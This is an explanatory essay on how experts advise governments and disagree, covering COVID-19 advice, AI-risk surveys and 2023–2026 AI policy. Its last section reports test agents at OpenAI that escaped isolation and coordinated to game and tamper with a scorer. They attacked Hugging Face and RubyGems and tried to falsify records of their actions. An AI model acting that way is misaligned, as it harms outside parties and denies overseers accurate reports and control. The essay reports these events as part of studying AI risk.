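Advice on masks changed faster. In February 2020, the US Surgeon General told the public to stop buying masks, saying that they did not protect ordinary people and that health workers needed them. People could reasonably see those two reasons as contradictory. The CDC recommended cloth face coverings in early April, and WHO followed in June.

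A later trial of about 340,000 adults in Bangladesh suggests the truth was in between. In villages where researchers promoted masks, mask-wearing rose from 13% to 42%, and confirmed symptomatic infections fell by about 9%. Officials could have said from the start that masks might help a little and that hospitals needed them more.

### SAGE's unanimous advice

SAGE met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, and more than 350 scientists contributed to its work (Hallett 2025, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*). After each meeting, officials wrote minutes setting out one agreed view. This practice goes back to a review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic by Deirdre Hine, who recommended giving ministers "a unified, rounded statement of scientific advice".

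According to its minutes of 13 March 2020, SAGE was "unanimous" that trying to suppress the virus completely would cause a second peak. It considered this a "near certainty" in countries such as China once restrictions ended.

The reasoning was sound but incomplete. If each infected person would infect three others in a population with no immunity, about two-thirds of people must be immune before the virus stops spreading without restrictions (1 − 1/3). If a country suppresses the first wave after only 5% have caught the virus, each infected person will still infect 2.85 others when life returns to normal (3 × 0.95). China did have an enormous wave when it dropped its restrictions in December 2022.

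By then, though, most people in China had received a vaccine. Britain began vaccinating in December 2020, nine months after SAGE's advice. A second peak is much less dangerous if it comes after vaccines, better treatments or enough tests to contain it. Nobody could promise a vaccine in March 2020, but the prospect of one was a reason to delay infections. SAGE was right that the virus would return, but that alone was a poor argument against suppressing it.

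SAGE's modellers had also been slow to model the alternative, lockdown, in detail. John Edmunds, one of them, told the Inquiry that this was because it wasn't clear to him that such measures were "politically acceptable". But ministers were relying on the scientists to tell them what was possible. If advisers leave out an option because they expect ministers to reject it, ministers may never learn that they should consider it.

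SAGE members had little chance to discover the misunderstanding because they heard almost nothing about how ministers used their work. James Rubin, who chaired the subgroup on behaviour, said its advice "often appeared to disappear into a black hole".

### The argument over groupthink

In October 2021, two committees of MPs concluded that ministers and their advisers had shared a fatalistic belief that most people would catch the virus. The committees saw this as a sign of groupthink and said that ministers and advisers should have learned more from East Asia. In July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry made a similar criticism of planning before the pandemic, saying that officials had prepared mainly for flu and that advisers had too little freedom to dissent. It recommended bringing in groups of outsiders, known as red teams, to challenge official plans.

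GO-Science, the government science office that ran SAGE's secretariat, rejects the charge. In its closing submissions to the Inquiry, it argues that critics misunderstood the word "consensus". It says SAGE's task was to summarise the state of knowledge, including how uncertain it was, which did not require anyone to suppress dissent. The modellers' motto was "tell me why I am wrong". When one team's estimate of how fast the virus was spreading differed from the rest, the modellers checked whether that team had used different data or assumptions. If the estimate still held up, they widened the stated uncertainty.

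This is a good way to find errors in a calculation, but it is less good at exposing an assumption that everyone involved shares. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, acknowledged a tendency to appoint scientists who were already known. Leon Danon, a member of the modelling subgroup, told the Inquiry that teams from two London universities had dominated the subgroup, which he thought made its advice less robust.

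GO-Science also argues that SAGE guarded against groupthink by publishing its minutes. But the government did not begin publishing them until late May 2020, too late for outside scientists to challenge the unanimous advice of 13 March.

In her 2025 report, Hallett is less critical of SAGE, finding that it "did work well" and that the consensus method was, on balance, effective. Graham Medley, who helped to lead the modelling subgroup, estimated that reaching a consensus delayed advice by two days at most, which Hallett considers worthwhile. But in March 2020 cases were doubling about every three and a half days, so a two-day delay meant almost 50% more cases and was worthwhile only if it led to noticeably better decisions.

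She also accepts some of the criticism. The minutes left out minority views that could have been important. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who advised the government, said that presenting a single view gave ministers too few options. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, conceded that this was a "potential weakness". He and Vallance did describe the range of opinion when they briefed the prime minister, but this helped only those at the briefing.

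The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because Hallett was judging two years of work, during which the data and the advice improved, while the MPs were most concerned about the first few weeks. Early advice matters most when a danger is moving fast, and a good average over two years can hide serious problems with that advice.

### How well experts forecast the pandemic

If experts had forecast the pandemic accurately, it would have mattered less how they combined their opinions. McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, tested the accuracy of such forecasts by surveying American disease modellers 13 times between February and May 2020. Forty-one experts took part, about 19 in a typical week. The experts gave ranges or probabilities, which McAndrew and Reich averaged into a single forecast.

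In the first four surveys, the experts' central forecast of confirmed cases by the end of the week was on average 51% too low. In the other nine, it averaged 2.5% too high. The true figure fell inside their 90% range all 13 times. Well-judged ranges would do this about a quarter of the time (0.9¹³), so theirs may have been slightly too wide, but the experts were not overconfident.

In five surveys from mid-March to early May, the group's central forecasts for American COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2020 ran from 150,000 to just over 250,000, but the country recorded 336,802. Again, the ranges were much better than the central figures. On 16 March, when the United States had recorded fewer than 100 deaths, the experts gave a 45% chance of more than 250,000. A government that asked only for their best guess would have missed this estimate of the risk, which was the most useful part of their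 answer.

*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) compared forecasts made in April 2020 by 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public. Each person gave a best guess and a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true number.

| Question | Experts' median | Public's median | Outcome | Experts whose range included it | Public whose range included it |
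|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths by the end of 2020 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections by the end of 2020 | 4 million | 250,000 | About 6.4 million | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 50 | 4.6 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 40 | 11.8 | 57% | 20% |

The experts did much better than the public, and better than the most numerate quarter of the public. But they were overconfident. If their ranges had been wide enough, all four percentages for experts would have been about 75%.

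The public's and the experts' forecasts of deaths look fairly similar, but they rested on very different beliefs. The public expected the disease to be rare and very deadly, while the experts expected it to be common and much less deadly, which was closer to the truth. The difference matters because someone who thinks infections are rare has less reason to worry about meeting friends.

Recchia and colleagues recruited their experts through social media, and nearly half were statisticians, so the results may not apply to SAGE's members. The two studies also used different questions and methods, so they can't show that American experts were better judges of uncertainty than British ones. But both groups underestimated the number of deaths. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, another British survey, found that healthcare workers questioned in March 2020 forecast better than other people but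 also underestimated the epidemic's size. Averaging opinions can cancel out individual mistakes, but it doesn't help when most people err in the same direction.

Computer models were not clearly better than people at forecasting. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* reports that in studies in Germany, Poland and the UK, people tended to beat individual models at forecasting covid-19 cases over the next few weeks, but a combination of models did better than people at forecasting deaths.

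### What advisers should tell ministers

The experts' record is a reason to give ministers a range of outcomes with probabilities, even when advisers agree on which is most likely. SAGE sometimes labelled its conclusions "high confidence" or "moderate confidence", and Whitty said it should have done so consistently from the start. Hallett recommends that future minutes state the group's confidence, explain the main uncertainties and list ministers' options.

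But a range can also hide a disagreement. Suppose infection-control specialists put the chance that airborne spread is important at 10%, and aerosol scientists put it at 80%. The average is 45%, which neither group believes. This doesn't matter for a cheap precaution such as opening windows, which both groups should support, but they may give opposite advice on buying respirators for all hospital staff. Ministers then need to know that the experts disagree, why, and what evidence would settle it.

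Jonathan Van-Tam, England's deputy chief medical officer, argued that if advisers gave a prime minister several opinions, the prime minister would simply ask which one to listen to, and one person's view would replace the tested judgement of many. Boris Johnson heard competing views on 20 September 2020, when he met several scientists who disagreed with the official advice. The next day SAGE listed a short lockdown among the measures to consider, and he did not impose one. It isn't clear how much the meeting influenced him, but a leader who hears from a few individuals can easily favour whoever recommends the least action.

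Advisers can reduce this risk by describing the disagreement between disciplines, with the evidence on each side, instead of presenting rival experts. This would also help protect the scientists. GO-Science cites a press survey from late 2021 in which three-quarters of the government's covid-19 advisers reported significant abuse, including some death threats.

Ministers also have to understand what they are told. Vallance wrote in his diary in July 2020 that Johnson "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". A growth rate with a confidence rating is not much use to a minister who has that difficulty. Advisers would be clearer if they said how many people are likely to be in hospital in two weeks if the government acts today, and how many if it waits another week.

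## Surveys and structured debates on why AI experts disagree

Most AI researchers think the possible harms of AI deserve more research, but their estimates of how likely the worst outcomes are range from almost zero to almost certain. These harms have no precedent and may be decades away, so researchers may have to wait that long to check their estimates. Forecasters who predicted in April 2020 how many people covid-19 would kill could check theirs within a year.

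### What the large surveys found

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 who had published in leading AI conferences or journals. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or leave humanity permanently and severely disempowered, was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher figures. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

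People can draw opposite conclusions from these figures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, cites the 38% as evidence of "a broad consensus" that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, is a significant threat. But the other 62% of respondents put the chance below 10%.

In the survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks should have a higher priority, but they disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would be better for humanity. This is the pattern to expect from the earlier rule for precautions, because research requires little sacrifice and a slowdown requires a lot.

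Critics suspected that worried researchers had been more eager to answer. Katja Grace gives several reasons to doubt this in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey. The invitation didn't mention risk, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of superhuman machines also gave a median of 5%.

An audience that chooses to attend an event about the danger can give very different answers. At the Harvard event described earlier, the median estimate before the discussion was about 50%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The wording of the question differed slightly, and AI had improved a great deal in the two years between the surveys, but the tenfold gap shows how much the results can depend on who takes part.

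The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such dates depend heavily on how researchers word the question. It also cites limited evidence that forecasters tend to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they make the forecast. The 2023 estimate of 24 years fits that pattern.

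AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but was still preparing the results in October 2025. The newest large survey is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which a team at MIT questioned 272 experts in late 2025. The team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasoning and then revise their answers. The experts thought that if current trends continued, 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With practical precautions, they thought five would still be above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power.

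The experts did not agree on priorities after three rounds of discussion. When they named their top three concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of lists, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

The Delphi figures describe much smaller disasters than extinction, although they look far more alarming than a 5% chance of it. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes the same problem with "p(doom)", the popular name for a person's estimate of the chance that AI ends in disaster. Some people use it to mean extinction, and others include permanent loss of control.

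### Whether sceptics are less familiar with the arguments

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts to look for the causes of their disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about one in ten replied. Most of the AI safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the study.

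The answers formed two clusters, though many respondents held views from both. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a system that misbehaved, and that others exaggerate catastrophic risks. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and gain control.

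Among all respondents, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that people overstate those risks, so at least about a fifth agreed with both statements. Agreement with such a general statement is weak evidence of how worried a respondent is.

Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain ideas from safety research. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. Another idea was scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Of the respondents who knew it well or fairly well, 15% thought people could always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from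 unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read the safety literature than people who find the idea far-fetched. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was also weak, at −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

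A few safety researchers could have produced much of that correlation. The averages Field reports for them appear to come from only seven people. If these seven rated their familiarity two points higher than everyone else did, on Field's scale from 0 to 4, they alone would produce a correlation of about −0.16, given a typical spread of ratings. This would be true even if familiarity made no difference among the other respondents.

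Field ran a more direct test of whether exposure to the arguments changes minds. Participants read a short text chosen at random, either one of three warnings about advanced technology or a magazine article on AI that did not mention extinction. The warnings had no clear effect. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Five minutes of reading also doesn't give people the understanding that comes from knowing a subject well.

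The AI Impacts result also counts against Field's explanation, since researchers who had barely considered the subject were no less worried than the rest. A sceptic could even argue that unfamiliarity with machine learning causes concern, because the most concerned people in Field's survey knew slightly less about it. Unfamiliarity may explain why some people are sceptical, but it looks like a poor explanation for the disagreement as a whole.

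### Eight weeks of argument

If people disagreed mainly because they hadn't heard each other's arguments, a long discussion should bring them together. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, had reason to try one. In its four-month tournament in 2022, described by Rose Hadshar, 89 experts disagreed widely about the danger from AI with 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

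In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) report on the follow-up, held in April and May 2023. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts worried about AI. For eight weeks the two groups read background material, argued online and by video call, and revised their forecasts. The main question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years.

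| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

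The concerned group began with an estimate 250 times as high as the sceptics' and ended with one about 170 times as high. That shift was not all due to persuasion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after the release of the AI model GPT-4. Misunderstanding can't explain much of the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

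Both groups expected very capable AI this century and saw a substantial chance of severe harm eventually. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people in everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had acquired dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

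A single question could hardly do much better than that, even if it seems disappointing. People who expect to learn something that will make them less worried should already be less worried. Suppose a participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of some reassuring event at 20%. If the event happens, their estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, their estimate will rise to 29.7%. The average, weighted by the likelihood of each result, is still 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7). The answer may change this person's estimate a great deal, even though they can't say in advance in which direction.

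The groups also wanted different evidence. Concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Many commonly debated topics, such as AI's near-term effect on the economy, would not have changed either group's estimates much.

Whether their own peers would change their minds was a highly informative question for both groups. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because group members would take a change of mind among people whose reasoning they trust as a sign of surprising new evidence. This is sensible for each person, but if everyone waits for their peers to change their minds first, the whole group may be slow to react, as in an information cascade.

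The organisers chose the participants because they disagreed, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, helped to find the concerned group, so the participants were not typical AI researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on the results, also objected to the focus on extinction, because he thought it was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general. The two sides might have been closer together on a broader question.

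### What a continuing panel expects

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a panel of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half the variation in experts' forecasts to differences between experts and about half to each expert's own uncertainty. Two experts with different best guesses may therefore consider much the same range of outcomes plausible.

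Headlines about expert surveys can misstate what the experts were asked. The institute's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, first reported that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The institute had actually asked them what share of the panel would choose that scenario as the closest to what happened. It corrected the post after a reader pointed out the difference.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports panellists' estimates, made in May and June 2026, of the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years. It gives separate figures for a scenario in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one in which AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

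| Catastrophe by | Experts' median if progress is slow | Experts' median if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Some of the disagreement about danger is therefore disagreement about how fast AI will progress. An expert who expects slow progress and one who expects rapid progress could give estimates of the risk this century that differ fivefold, even if they agree on everything else. But that difference is far too small to explain the gap in the adversarial collaboration, where the two groups' estimates differed more than a hundredfold.

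Without either scenario, the experts' median was 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares this with a 25% estimate from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, which the institute describes as a chance of extinction. But in the statement quoted in the treaty proposal, Amodei spoke of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which could mean much less than extinction, so the comparison probably exaggerates a real difference between his view and the experts'.

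The panel thought smaller disasters were far more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. The experts' answers about timing imply a roughly 15% chance of such an event by 2031.

That is hard to reconcile with the Delphi survey. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). The risks overlap, and the Delphi experts also counted severe damage to democracy or privacy, so the true gap is smaller. Still, policymakers could hear quite different messages depending on which expert panel they consulted.

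### The main positions on AI risk

The case for catastrophe in the near future usually begins with AI automating AI research. AI systems good at programming and mathematics help build better systems, which speed up the next round of research, until AI is far more capable than people. Developers can't be sure what goals such systems have. According to Prospect, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo considers AI's motives unknowable and dangerous and thinks existing systems already knowingly lie to users. The concerned group in the adversarial collaboration also argued that many large mammals died out when humans reached new continents, and that people may fare no better against something more intelligent than they are.

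For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Researchers at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. The company researchers may have known more about unreleased systems, but they may also overrate the technology because they work on it.

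By September 2026, people from both groups had taken up the question. Chan and Winter wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) with colleagues including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and senior figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed the best-known alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They call AI "normal" because they think it is comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society but gave people time to adapt. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan develop this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think that the speed at which people and organisations change will determine its effects. For example, AI may greatly speed up drug discovery,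 but companies will still have to test the drugs in clinical trials that take years.

Kapoor and colleagues chart views on AI by two questions: whether AI could transform society, and whether obstacles outside the technology will limit its effects. They argue that many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics answer yes to the first question but mistakenly ignore the second. Others take the obstacles seriously but treat existing institutions as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reforming those institutions and making society better able to withstand harm if somebody misuses AI or an AI system goes wrong.

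The obstacles may protect less than they seem to, since slow clinical trials would not stop the kind of hacker Charles Jones worries about. Kapoor and colleagues would answer that this is why they emphasise resilience. They also take self-improving AI seriously enough to test for it. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

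The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the phrase "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and that using one name for protein-folding programs, chess programs and chatbots is partly marketing. On this view, "What is the probability that AI will end humanity?" is a poor question to ask experts, because it treats many different tools as one thing with a single future.

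### Which disagreements new evidence can settle

Evidence can settle disputes about how fast AI is improving, and in 2026 it often came sooner than experts expected. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts how likely it was that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. The median answer was 60%, but a quarter of the experts said 30% or less and another quarter said 81% or more. A year later, Live Science reported that OpenAI's agents had solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem.

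The panel also forecast the length of software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In spring 2026, the median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. While the survey was still open, METR reported that a model had reached 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

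Some worried forecasters have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group with short timelines, three-quarters of whom saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Their median forecasts on tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. By contrast, on the 38 short-term questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and experts did equally well overall, and both underestimated AI progress. These results are a good reason to expect faster progress, but they are weaker evidence about catastrophe, since someone can be right about test scores and wrong about whether capable systems will act against people.

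Rapid progress seems to have brought some forecasters closer together. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them roughly halved. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25, so its gap with the experts widened. The ratings measure how much people think AI will matter, and people can agree on that while disagreeing about how dangerous it is.

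Disagreements about worldview are harder to settle, because each side can interpret the same result as consistent with its own view. A computer can check a mathematical proof, so Kapoor and colleagues can treat the Millennium Prize result as progress on the kind of task where they expect it. Someone who fears an intelligence explosion can treat the same result as a step towards AI that does its own research. The adversarial collaboration had the same difficulty. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps, while the concerned group gave such arguments more weight.

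Better measurement helps only if people agree beforehand on what the result would mean. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters, grew out of disagreement about what tests of AI's research ability imply for the wider world. The tests by Kapoor and colleagues are promising because people could more easily agree on what a positive result would mean. If reviewers started accepting papers that AI agents had written without help, it would be much harder to defend the claim that AI struggles with open-ended work.

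No experiment can settle disagreements about values, such as how much certainty a government needs before it restricts people's freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, first published in 2024 and reposted in 2026, that estimates of extinction risk are guesses not based on a tested method. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel. But they think a democratic state should not limit freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Grace replies in the FAQ that governments can't avoid guessing, because a decision to rush a technology also depends on a guess about what it will do. She still treats the survey figures as rough estimates and a reason to investigate further.

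People who disagree about the facts can also share values. If an existential catastrophe killed all eight billion people alive, even the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% would mean almost ten million expected deaths. Several sceptics told Rosenberg and colleagues that they found their own estimates worryingly high. One wrote that governments should respond the same way whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity is 1% or 25%.

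## AI warnings and the response to them, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Until then, researchers who worried privately could not be sure that respected colleagues felt the same. The statement made the worry common knowledge but did not commit the signatories to any action.

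Governments reacted quickly at first. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. The signatories promised to cooperate on research but set no limits on what companies could build.

Political interest in the danger then faded. In January 2025 President Trump revoked an order that had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the US government. The next month, at a summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. But that September California enacted SB 53, which requires AI developers to be more open and protects whistleblowers. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Anthropic was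 the only major AI company to support it publicly.

Amodei complained about these swings in a January 2026 essay, as reported by SiliconANGLE (2026). He thought that talk of AI doom had peaked in 2023 and 2024, when it was often exaggerated, and had since declined even though the real danger was considerably closer in 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran tens of thousands of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, and meant to keep each one isolated. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to.

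OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that many of the agents had impossible tasks and worked out within hours how to fake the answers. Their recorded reasoning shows that the agents expected an automated scorer to check how they had got those answers, so they began working together to fool it or tamper with it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Many noted that the attack was unethical or outside their task, but joined in anyway.

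The expectation was wrong. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's scorer did not check the method, so the agents gained nothing.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at events between 7 and 13 July, and did not examine the company's safeguards or its response. The evidence on whether OpenAI missed earlier signs therefore comes from the company. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say they noted any important removals.

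By its account, agents first left messages for one another on 12 May, and an internal team noticed the messages and forbidden internet access in late May. On 5 July, security staff began dealing with an outage the agents had caused. The leaders in charge did not know what the messages meant, and testing resumed. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and two days later the company disclosed that its agents were responsible.

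Somebody at OpenAI therefore had important evidence roughly seven weeks before the company understood it. The information didn't reach the people who could have stopped the tests, even though no expert needed persuading and no voters or rivals stood in the way.

Other warnings stayed inside companies for longer. OpenAI's agents broke into RubyGems, an online coding service, months before they attacked Hugging Face. Alaska Native News' *‘Hit the Brakes’* notes that the press revealed this only in September. METR had also documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

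OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, agreed in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and feared that it might be the last clear one. Later agents may conceal their actions better, and companies may hide the problem too. Cotra had expected to find a few agents stealing answers, and was surprised by the scale of their cooperation and by their attempts to falsify records of what they had done. She thinks agents could probably set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company within six months (by the end of February 2027).

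### What people agreed to do

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI says its agents attacked Hugging Face | 0 |
| 28 July | AI company employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* | 7 |
| 4 September | Members of Congress introduce a bill to ban superintelligence | 45 |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for AI companies to slow down | 53 |
| 29 September | Trump and six executives sign a voluntary accord | 70 |
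| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 118 |
| 30 November | Amodei proposes safety legislation | 132 |

*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signers when it appeared (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and soon had more than 1,300. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". SmarterX lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist among them. The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. That helps explain why so many could agree, since people who put the danger at 5% and those who put it at 60% can both want the ability to slow AI development.

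Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The demands became stronger in September, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at 10%. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* (2026), which is hostile to the warnings, reports that Evan Hubinger, a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance higher the next day. Hubinger acknowledged that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence, but he did not resign.

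Amodei then argued that companies should slow down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because agents more capable than those that attacked Hugging Face could do far more damage. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes what he wanted: outside evaluators working permanently inside each company, cooperation between companies in democratic countries, and then talks with authoritarian governments. He hoped to gain a year or two for safety research. Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed.

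Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes the more detailed proposals that Anthropic's CEO made on 30 November. They include giving the government power to block unsafe models, and possibly waiting 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop a stronger one. Casar replied that "laws are better" than blog posts and renewed his call for a ban.

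The White House accord of 29 September came closest to a national agreement. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president. They promised to monitor their models, check those controls internally, hire an outside evaluator and put a board committee in charge of the process. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor and no testing method. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive among those who attended without signing.

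A weak first agreement can lead to a strong one, as the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer did, but it can also remove the pressure to reach a strong one.

The US government could move much faster. On 12 June its Commerce Department cut off foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models on national security grounds. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. Anthropic says it had about 90 minutes' notice and received no specific reasons, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). Officials who are convinced of a threat can evidently act without waiting for consensus. Outsiders cannot judge whether this was a well-founded precaution or a false alarm.

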